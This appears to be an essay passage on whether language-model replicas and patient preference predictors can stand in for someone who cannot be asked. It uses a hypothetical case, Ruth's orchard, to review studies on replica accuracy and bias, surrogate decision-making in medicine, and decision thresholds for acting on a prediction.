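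Centaur's critics are more concerned with the claim that it models human cognition. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur models behaviour without proposing a mechanism, and would probably fit any data with enough statistical regularity, including non-human data. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that a system that thinks and one that doesn't could produce the same outputs, so Centaur's supporters need to defend the assumption that similar behaviour is enough to make it a model of cognition.

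Ruth's system could still use such a model even if all this is true, since it only has to simulate her answers. *Not Even Wrong* anticipates the obvious reply that predicting behaviour without a mechanism is impressive. The criticism matters more when a question is unlike anything in the data. There would be reason to expect a model with the right mechanism to keep working there, but a model that has learned only regularities may fail because those regularities no longer hold.

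### Recurring faults

**Replicas resemble one another more than people do.** In the 19 studies, their answers varied less than people's on 154 of 164 outcomes. Personal data moved the replicas' answers away from those the same model gave without it, but not far enough. The average move was 17.5% of the scale, and the replicas' answers were still an average of 25.2% of the scale away from the people's actual answers.

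Park and colleagues found that richer data can partly correct this. Replicas given only demographic facts agreed with the model's generic answers 75% of the time and with the person 61%. Replicas given interviews and surveys agreed with the generic answers 64% of the time and with the person 73%. The spread of the replicas' answers also rose, from 70% to 87% of the spread among the participants' answers.

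Some loss of variation is also a reasonable response to uncertainty. If a model can't predict whether Ruth would answer 2 or 6, 4 is a sensible guess for keeping the average error small. But 4 describes Ruth badly, and a system that must either flood her field or leave it dry can't act on a middle answer.

A replica may stereotype the person it copies by relying too heavily on age, race or politics. Peng and colleagues found that replicas given full personal data gave answers that differed by only 13.2% of the scale from those of replicas given just demographic facts. This was about half as much as they differed from the actual people's answers. A replica of Ruth might similarly answer that she would resent the county because she is an elderly landowner, or that she would put the trees first because she is a widow.

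The defence is again that better data help. The replicas built from interviews and surveys agreed with the person only 3.6 percentage points more often than they agreed with a prediction from five demographic facts. They also made people's opinions look too predictable from their politics. The average strength of the correlation between attitudes and ideology was 0.26 for the participants, 0.38 for these replicas and 0.57 for replicas given only demographic facts.

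In the 19 studies, replicas tended to be more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. Park and colleagues found accuracy gaps of 2.7 points by education and 2.6 by income for their best-informed replicas, but the gaps in how consistently people answered were larger, at 3.5 and 3.9 points. At least on the GSS, some groups may therefore be harder to predict because their answers change more, as well as because the model knows less about them.

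Replicas are more knowledgeable and more rational than the people they imitate. In the 19 studies, they showed near-perfect knowledge where their human counterparts made mistakes. They also failed to reproduce the attraction effect, in which adding a clearly worse option makes a similar but better one more popular. They showed a strong default effect, the tendency to keep a preselected option, in a well-known experiment but not in a new one of the same kind. They may have learned the published result without learning to behave like the participants.

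Richer data didn't correct this fault in the economic games. In one game, each participant could send money to a partner, who received more than the participant gave up and could return some of it. People sent 68% of their money on average, but their replicas sent 52%. Fine-tuned replicas were too generous instead of too cautious, sending 90%. A replica of Ruth that leaned towards the most profitable choice might accept a third offer for the orchard after she had refused two.

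Peng and colleagues suggest treating replicas as well-informed advisers instead of copies. This is attractive if we want Ruth's idealised preferences, since a Ruth who understood the flood maps would be a better guide than one who misread them. But the corrections are based on how the language model represents a sensible person, and Ruth might have understood the maps perfectly and still made a choice that looked unwise.

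Replicas also tend to give more socially desirable answers than the people they are modeled on. They were more likely to say that others are fair and trustworthy, and their answers showed more willingness to pay taxes for everyone's healthcare, more acceptance of hiring algorithms and less concern about targeted advertising. They captured differences between people less accurately when one answer was clearly more respectable. Peng and colleagues think the base model's training may be responsible, including the stage that uses human feedback to make it more agreeable.

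The evidence of political bias is weaker. On 92 GSS questions related to ideology, Park and colleagues found almost no overall shift to the left or right in their best-informed replicas. That is good evidence against a simple partisan slant on those questions, but it doesn't test whether the replicas present people as kinder than they are. Ruth used to say that neighbours come first, and a replica biased towards respectable answers might give that statement too much weight.

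A human reviewer may not notice these errors, because experience with people may not help much in predicting how their replicas will go wrong. Peng and colleagues asked 68 people, mainly scholars and managers, to predict the average results of five experiments for both humans and replicas. Their ranges of predictions included the true effect among humans in all five experiments, but missed the effect among replicas in three.

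### Whether newer models do better

Switching from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 5.5 raised GSS accuracy for every kind of replica in Park and colleagues, by 3.5 to 4.5 percentage points. The replicas with interviews and surveys improved from 68.3% to 72.8%, and those with only demographic facts improved from 56.2% to 60.4%. Detailed personal data therefore improved the newer model's accuracy by little or no more than it had improved the older model's. The two versions also used different prompts, although the researchers found that the older version's extra instructions didn't help the newer model.

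But the newer interview replicas were slightly worse than the older ones at predicting people's choices in the economic games, and they exaggerated the effects of experiments more, by a median factor of 5.2 compared with 3.3. In the 19 studies, switching from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, DeepSeek or Gemini 3 Pro didn't produce a better replica overall. The best version used GPT-4.1 with its randomness set to zero and reached a correlation of 0.23.

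Newer replicas also answer much more consistently than earlier ones. When Park and colleagues ran the interview and survey replicas twice, the replicas gave the same GSS answer 95% of the time, while the participants themselves did so 80% of the time over two weeks. The earlier GPT-4o interview replicas were about as consistent as people. Ruth's system therefore couldn't test an answer by asking her replica again, because the replica would probably repeat a wrong answer.

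### Whether a replica changes its mind as the person would

The county's question involves flood maps that Ruth never saw, so her replica has to predict how she would respond to new information. Researchers could test this ability directly by recording a person's view, giving her an argument or a month to think, and asking again. They would give the replica her first answer and the same argument, then check whether it changed its answer when she did. They would need to look separately at the people who changed their minds, because if only 10% did, replicas that always predicted no change would be right 90% of the time.

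In Park and colleagues' study, participants answered the same questions again two weeks later, with no new arguments in between, and stayed in the same condition of each experiment. The researchers chose a short interval in which few attitudes should change. The retest is therefore good for measuring consistency, but it doesn't test how reflection changes people's answers.

Their five experiments come closer, because they changed what participants read or imagined and compared the groups. In one, people read about a nursing-home employee who had switched patients' medications either deliberately or by accident. Those who read that the switch was deliberate were more likely to choose tasks about blaming the employee. Replicas based on interviews and surveys showed the same pattern about twice as strongly. Across the five experiments, the replicas' effects were a median of 4.9 times as large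 as the human ones, although experiments with larger human effects generally had larger simulated effects.

The replicas were much worse at predicting which groups would react more strongly. In 30 comparisons between groups, the human participants showed two reliable differences. The replicas showed 12, 11 of which the participants hadn't shown. These results are about groups, so they don't show how often a replica is wrong about whether one person will change their mind, but they give little reason to trust a prediction that Ruth in particular would change hers.

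Defenders can point out that these replicas had no examples of how each person responded to arguments. Fine-tuning on other participants' responses to the same experiments reduced the median exaggeration to about 1, though in one experiment the replicas then showed no effect. Records of times when Ruth changed her mind would be more useful for her replica. If her letters described how she opposed a footpath across her land, then allowed it after meeting the families who would use it, they would provide some evidence of what persuaded her. An interviewer could also have shown her an older flood map while she was well, asked what she would do, and asked again a week later.

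## Letting a predictor decide for someone who cannot be asked

Somebody has to decide whether the replica's answer should count as Ruth's, however good the replica is. Hospitals have faced a similar question for decades, because doctors often have to treat people who are unconscious or have severe dementia, most of whom never wrote down what they wanted.

### Substituted judgment

When a patient can't decide, doctors usually turn to a surrogate, often a close relative. In many places the surrogate is supposed to choose what the patient would have chosen, a standard called substituted judgment. If a comatose patient's kidneys fail and he would have agreed to dialysis, the surrogate should agree to it, even if she would refuse it for herself. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (2026) separates the standard into a factual question about what the patient would have decided and a moral claim that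 people should act on the answer. A predictor can help only with the factual question. The main alternative to substituted judgment is the best-interests standard, under which the surrogate chooses what would be best for the patient's overall well-being.

Relatives often guess wrong about what a patient would want. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) reviewed 16 studies in which patients said what they would want in imagined emergencies and their surrogates guessed the answers. Across 2,595 pairs, the surrogates were right 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patient did no better than next of kin, and discussing the subject beforehand didn't help.

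A 2024 review, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, found a similar median agreement of 71%, with results from 33% to 100%. It includes a 1994 study in which surrogates who had discussed the patient's preferences were considerably more accurate, so some conversations may help. But *I Wish I Knew* (2025), which looks at older couples, concludes from earlier research that neither formal planning nor informal talks easily improve accuracy.

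High agreement between surrogates and patients can mean little when nearly all patients give the same answer. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios* (2013), 200 patients said whether they would want a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke, and their surrogates predicted the answer correctly 96% of the time. But 195 of the patients wanted the drug, so a surrogate who always said yes would have been right 97.5% of the time. The surrogates identified only one of the five patients who would have refused. Kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect, was 0.18 for this question and −0.02 for the hardest question.

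This helps explain why *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) describes surrogates as no more reliable than chance. That description is too harsh if chance means tossing a coin, but fair for some questions if it means guessing based on what most people want.

### Predicting from a group or from one person's words

If surrogates are little better than a guess based on what most people want, a rule based on what most people want might replace them. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, tested a very simple rule, which predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance that he will end up able to reason, remember and communicate. In the same set of cases, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and surrogates were right 78.4% of the time. These cases were easier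 than average, but the rule used no information about who the patients were.

In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler developed the idea into a formal proposal called the **patient preference predictor**. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (2026) explains that researchers would survey many people about imaginary medical situations and record details such as their age, religion, education, attitudes and experiences. A statistical model would then estimate how likely a patient with similar characteristics is to want a treatment.

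Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) proposed a version for individuals, the P4, in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*. Their example is S, a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state whose husband and parents disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue. A population model might predict that most women like her would refuse it. The P4 would be a language model fine-tuned on her own emails, health records, questionnaire answers and other material, and it might predict that S would accept it.

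The P4 is also meant to predict how certain S would be and how she would want others to make the decision. She might prefer to leave it to her husband even if he guessed wrong. Ruth might likewise have cared more about who decided the fate of her orchard than about what they decided.

### Tests in 2025 and 2026

*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (Starke et al., 2025) reports the first machine-learning predictor. It used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict who would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) if their heart stopped. One model used demographic facts, another added information likely to be in health records, and a third added personal preferences. All three predicted better than the participants' partners, and the best was 70.6% accurate.

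The Code & Cure podcast episode *When Algorithms Know Your End-Of-Life Wishes Better Than Loved Ones* reports that the partners were about 58% accurate and that many of them answered "I don't know". If those answers counted as mistakes, the partners who did guess were right more than 58% of the time. The hosts also say that demographic facts predicted people's choices better than their stated values did, which is awkward for anyone hoping to base predictions on the patient's own reasons.

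Language models have produced similar scores on simulated patients. *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, by Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, tested GPT-4 on 50 artificial patients choosing between cancer treatments. After seeing 28 choices by each patient, GPT-4 predicted 20 more with 70.5% accuracy. *CAN AI LEARN PATIENT PREFERENCES?* (2026), by the same researchers, tested it on choices between donor kidneys by 605 artificial patients. A statistical model fitted to real patients had generated these choices, and real people may be less consistent. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 75.5% when it saw one earlier choice to 80.0% when it saw five. Because it did so well with one example, much of its success may have come from predicting what most patients would prefer.

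*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) is less encouraging about language models. Showing them 20 of a person's moral choices about who should receive a kidney hardly improved their predictions. A small neural network trained on the same 20 choices reached 82%, or 76% when people could express indecision. The examples therefore contained enough information for better predictions, but the language models made little use of it.

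*Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing an AI delegate. In the study, 15 adults trained an agent called ACPAgent to speak for them if they lost the capacity to decide for themselves. Each person described their values, read five scenarios about a worsening illness, and chose whether to have CPR in each. They saw the agent's recommendation and its reasons only after choosing.

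Participants said they agreed with 65 of the 75 recommendations, or 86.7%. The National University of Singapore's project page, *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, cites this figure to support its own prototype. But in nine of the 65 cases, the person had first chosen the opposite and changed their mind after reading the agent's argument. The agent matched the original choice 56 times, or 75%. Giving everyone the most common answer for each scenario would have matched 53 of the original choices. With 15 people, a difference of three answers is weak evidence that personalised training helped.

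None of these tests allowed a predictor to decide for a real patient.

### What authority a prediction has

Even an accurate prediction isn't consent. A shopkeeper who correctly predicts that you would buy a coat still can't charge your card for it. An unconscious patient can't consent to anything, though, and her husband's guess isn't her consent either. But people could agree to the method in advance. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler suggested in 2007 that people could choose between a surrogate and a predictor in an advance directive, which records their wishes for future treatment.

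*The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026), a reply to critics of the P4, suggests another approach, in which the model drafts a directive for the person to correct and approve while she is still well. Her signature would then give the document authority. Ruth's instruction to do as she would want gives her system some authority, but it doesn't show that she would have accepted a guess about the orchard.

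Other critics object to the evidence behind a prediction. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (2026) argues that population models threaten autonomy because a medical decision should reflect the patient's own values, not correlations with her race or age. The P4 was supposed to solve this, but the paper argues that it is either unhelpful or unnecessary. Ruth's case shows why the worry is plausible. A friend can read a letter that says what should happen to the orchard, so the model is unnecessary unless nothing she wrote bears on the question, and then it may have to rely on what other people think.

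A predictor can help without making the decision when evidence of a person's wishes exists but nobody has time to find it. Earp and colleagues imagine a model that cites an email from 1990 in which a man wrote that he would never want to be kept alive unable to communicate. His family could check the email and decide how much weight to give it, without deferring to the model. The model might still give a plausible reason that had little to do with how it reached its prediction, so the family should judge the email itself rather than rely on the model's confidence.

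The person may also have changed. According to *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, about 30% of patients change their end-of-life preferences unpredictably, so a perfect model of someone's past preferences could still be wrong about her present ones. Defenders of predictors reply that old directives and relatives' memories have the same weakness. Earp and colleagues would also consider anything the patient can still express. If Ruth had survived her stroke and become distressed whenever she saw a picture of the orchard under water, her distress would have been evidence about her preferences, even if she could not have explained it.

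Changing preferences make predictors hard to check. *Predicting patient reported outcome measures* (2024) points out that nobody has the true answer once a patient has lost capacity, and that hindsight can distort what survivors say. Earp and colleagues suggest studying people close to losing capacity. Researchers would make predictions from older data, then compare them with what the person said shortly before losing capacity and, where possible, after recovering.

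People with a stake in the decision can also influence the data. One version of the P4 would ask relatives about the patient after she had lost capacity. In S's case, her husband and parents would be supplying evidence for their own sides. A model trained on orders in medical records would learn what hospitals did as well as what patients wanted. A study cited in *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* (2026) found that such orders matched patients' stated wishes only 30.2% of the time.

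Whoever runs the model can choose the question, and small changes in wording can alter a language model's answer. Somebody who wanted the orchard flooded could keep rephrasing the question until the replica's output supported flooding. Running the model locally and getting permission in advance, as Earp and colleagues propose, would protect the person's privacy but wouldn't prevent such rephrasing. A neutral person should fix the wording beforehand and keep a record of every run. Predictors can also influence living people, as ACPAgent may have done when nine answers changed.

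Average accuracy also doesn't show whose preferences a predictor gets wrong. In one survey cited by Shalowitz and colleagues, 75% of American adults said they would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. A rule that followed the majority would be wrong about everyone who did want to be kept alive, including those who wanted it for religious reasons. A predictor that was right about 80% of the people in a large group and 30% of those in a group a quarter its size would have an overall accuracy of 70%. Surrogates can also be less accurate for some groups than for others. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* (2019) cites a study of African-American dialysis patients in which only 35% of surrogates agreed with the patient about the goals of care. Testers should therefore compare predictors with surrogates separately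 for each group.

Some surrogates don't accept that a prediction should settle the decision. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* (2022) reports interviews with 26 people who had made decisions as surrogates. Twenty-one supported using predictors, but a common view was that surrogates should decide how to use them. Some feared that hospitals would use them to deny expensive care. The other five would not use one because they based their decisions on the patient's best interests. Predictions could still be useful for such decisions, since what someone prefers affects what is good for her. Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues (2026) propose this use in *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement*.

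Most researchers want a predictor to advise the surrogate, not replace her. That is sensible while the two are similarly accurate, but it leaves open what should happen when they disagree. One group of critics argues that a predictor should overrule surrogates or settle disputes among them only if it is demonstrably more accurate than they are. No predictor tested so far meets that standard for real patients.

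### The dead, voters and negotiators

The medical arguments apply somewhat differently if Ruth has died. She can't recover and correct the system, her comfort can no longer guide the decision, and her preferences can't change. People normally control what happens to their property after death by writing a will, which others can check for signs of pressure or forgery. A replica could help interpret an unclear will. But if its answers counted as new instructions, whoever ran the replica could in effect rewrite the will.

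AI delegates might also vote for absent people. Here the kind of error matters more than its frequency. Suppose 10,000 people can't attend a vote, and 5,500 of them oppose flooding farmland. If their delegates make random mistakes 30% of the time, they should cast about

0.7 × 5,500 + 0.3 × 4,500 = 5,200

votes against, so the result stays the same. Now suppose the delegates are 88% accurate, but all 1,200 mistakes consist of voting for flooding on behalf of someone who opposed it. They cast only 4,300 votes against, and the flooding goes ahead. Replicas tend to give socially desirable answers, so shared errors of this kind are a realistic danger. Delegates would need checking against a random sample of real voters, for the direction of their errors as well as the number.

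A delegate that negotiates has to know the least its owner would accept, which can't be read from preference scores. If the county had Ruth's letters and a similar model, it could also estimate her lowest price and offer no more. A cautious system could treat the higher of the two offers she refused as a limit, bargaining for more but needing a person's approval to accept less.

Several participants in the ACPAgent study wanted a similar arrangement, in which the agent argued for them but a human approved the decision. Others imagined a legal proxy that could defend their earlier wishes if relatives quarrelled. A proxy would need to be more accurate than an advocate, because it may act on a mistake before anyone can catch it.

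### When Ruth's system should act

To decide whether to flood the lower field, Ruth's system needs a probability and an estimate of the harm from each mistake. Let p be the probability that she would have agreed. Suppose she would have rated losing the orchard against her wishes as a cost of 90 points. Refusing when she would have agreed costs 30, because the village goes unprotected for a winter but the county can ask again next year. Correct decisions cost nothing. Flooding has the lower expected cost when

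(1 − p) × 90 < p × 30

or, rearranged,

p > 90 / (90 + 30) = 75%.

| Probability that Ruth would agree | Expected cost of flooding | Expected cost of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 36 | 18 |
| 75% | 22.5 | 22.5 |
| 90% | 9 | 27 |

Reversibility changes the threshold by changing how much harm a wrong decision does. If the system could move the trees uphill first, wrongly flooding the field might lose only 30 points, and a probability above 50% would be enough to justify flooding it.

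The system shouldn't use the predictor's average accuracy as p, because a model that is right 70% of the time may have very high confidence in one answer and very little in another. In the kidney test, GPT-4's average confidence was close to its average accuracy, but this doesn't show that its confidence was higher when it was right. Testers would have to collect all the answers a model gave with 90% confidence and check that about 90% of them were correct.

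Even then, the county's question may be unlike the test questions. Suppose the predictor gives a 90% probability that Ruth would agree, but there is only a 60% chance that its past performance applies to this case. If it doesn't apply, the system treats her answer as a coin toss. The adjusted probability is

0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 50% = 74%

which is just below the threshold.

The amount of harm is also uncertain. If losing the orchard could do anywhere from 60 to 150 points of harm, the threshold could be anywhere from 67% to 83%. The system could therefore flood the field if the predicted probability is above 83% and refuse if it is below 67%. Between those figures, the decision depends on a guess about how much Ruth would have minded, so the system should first consider waiting.

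At 74% and the original costs, refusing is slightly better than flooding and has an expected cost of 22.2 points. Suppose a month's delay costs 4 points because of the risk of an early flood, and let q be the chance that the delay reveals what Ruth wanted. Waiting is worthwhile if

q × 22.2 > 4

or q is above about 18%. If Ruth is recovering from her stroke and has a 30% chance of being able to answer within a month, the system should wait. If she is dead and the only hope is a 5% chance of finding a relevant letter, it should fall back on a default now.

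Ideally Ruth would have chosen the default herself, for example by naming a friend to decide. If she didn't, the system should prefer the option that is easier to undo, here refusing for one winter. Hospitals have a similar reason to attempt resuscitation when they know nothing about a patient's wishes, because they can stop treatment later but can't reverse a death.

That default is reasonable only if a winter's delay is safe for the village. If people might drown, wrongly refusing could lose 270 points instead of 30, and the threshold for flooding would fall to 25%. The county would also have good reason to protect the village regardless of the prediction, because Ruth's neighbours could still speak for themselves.
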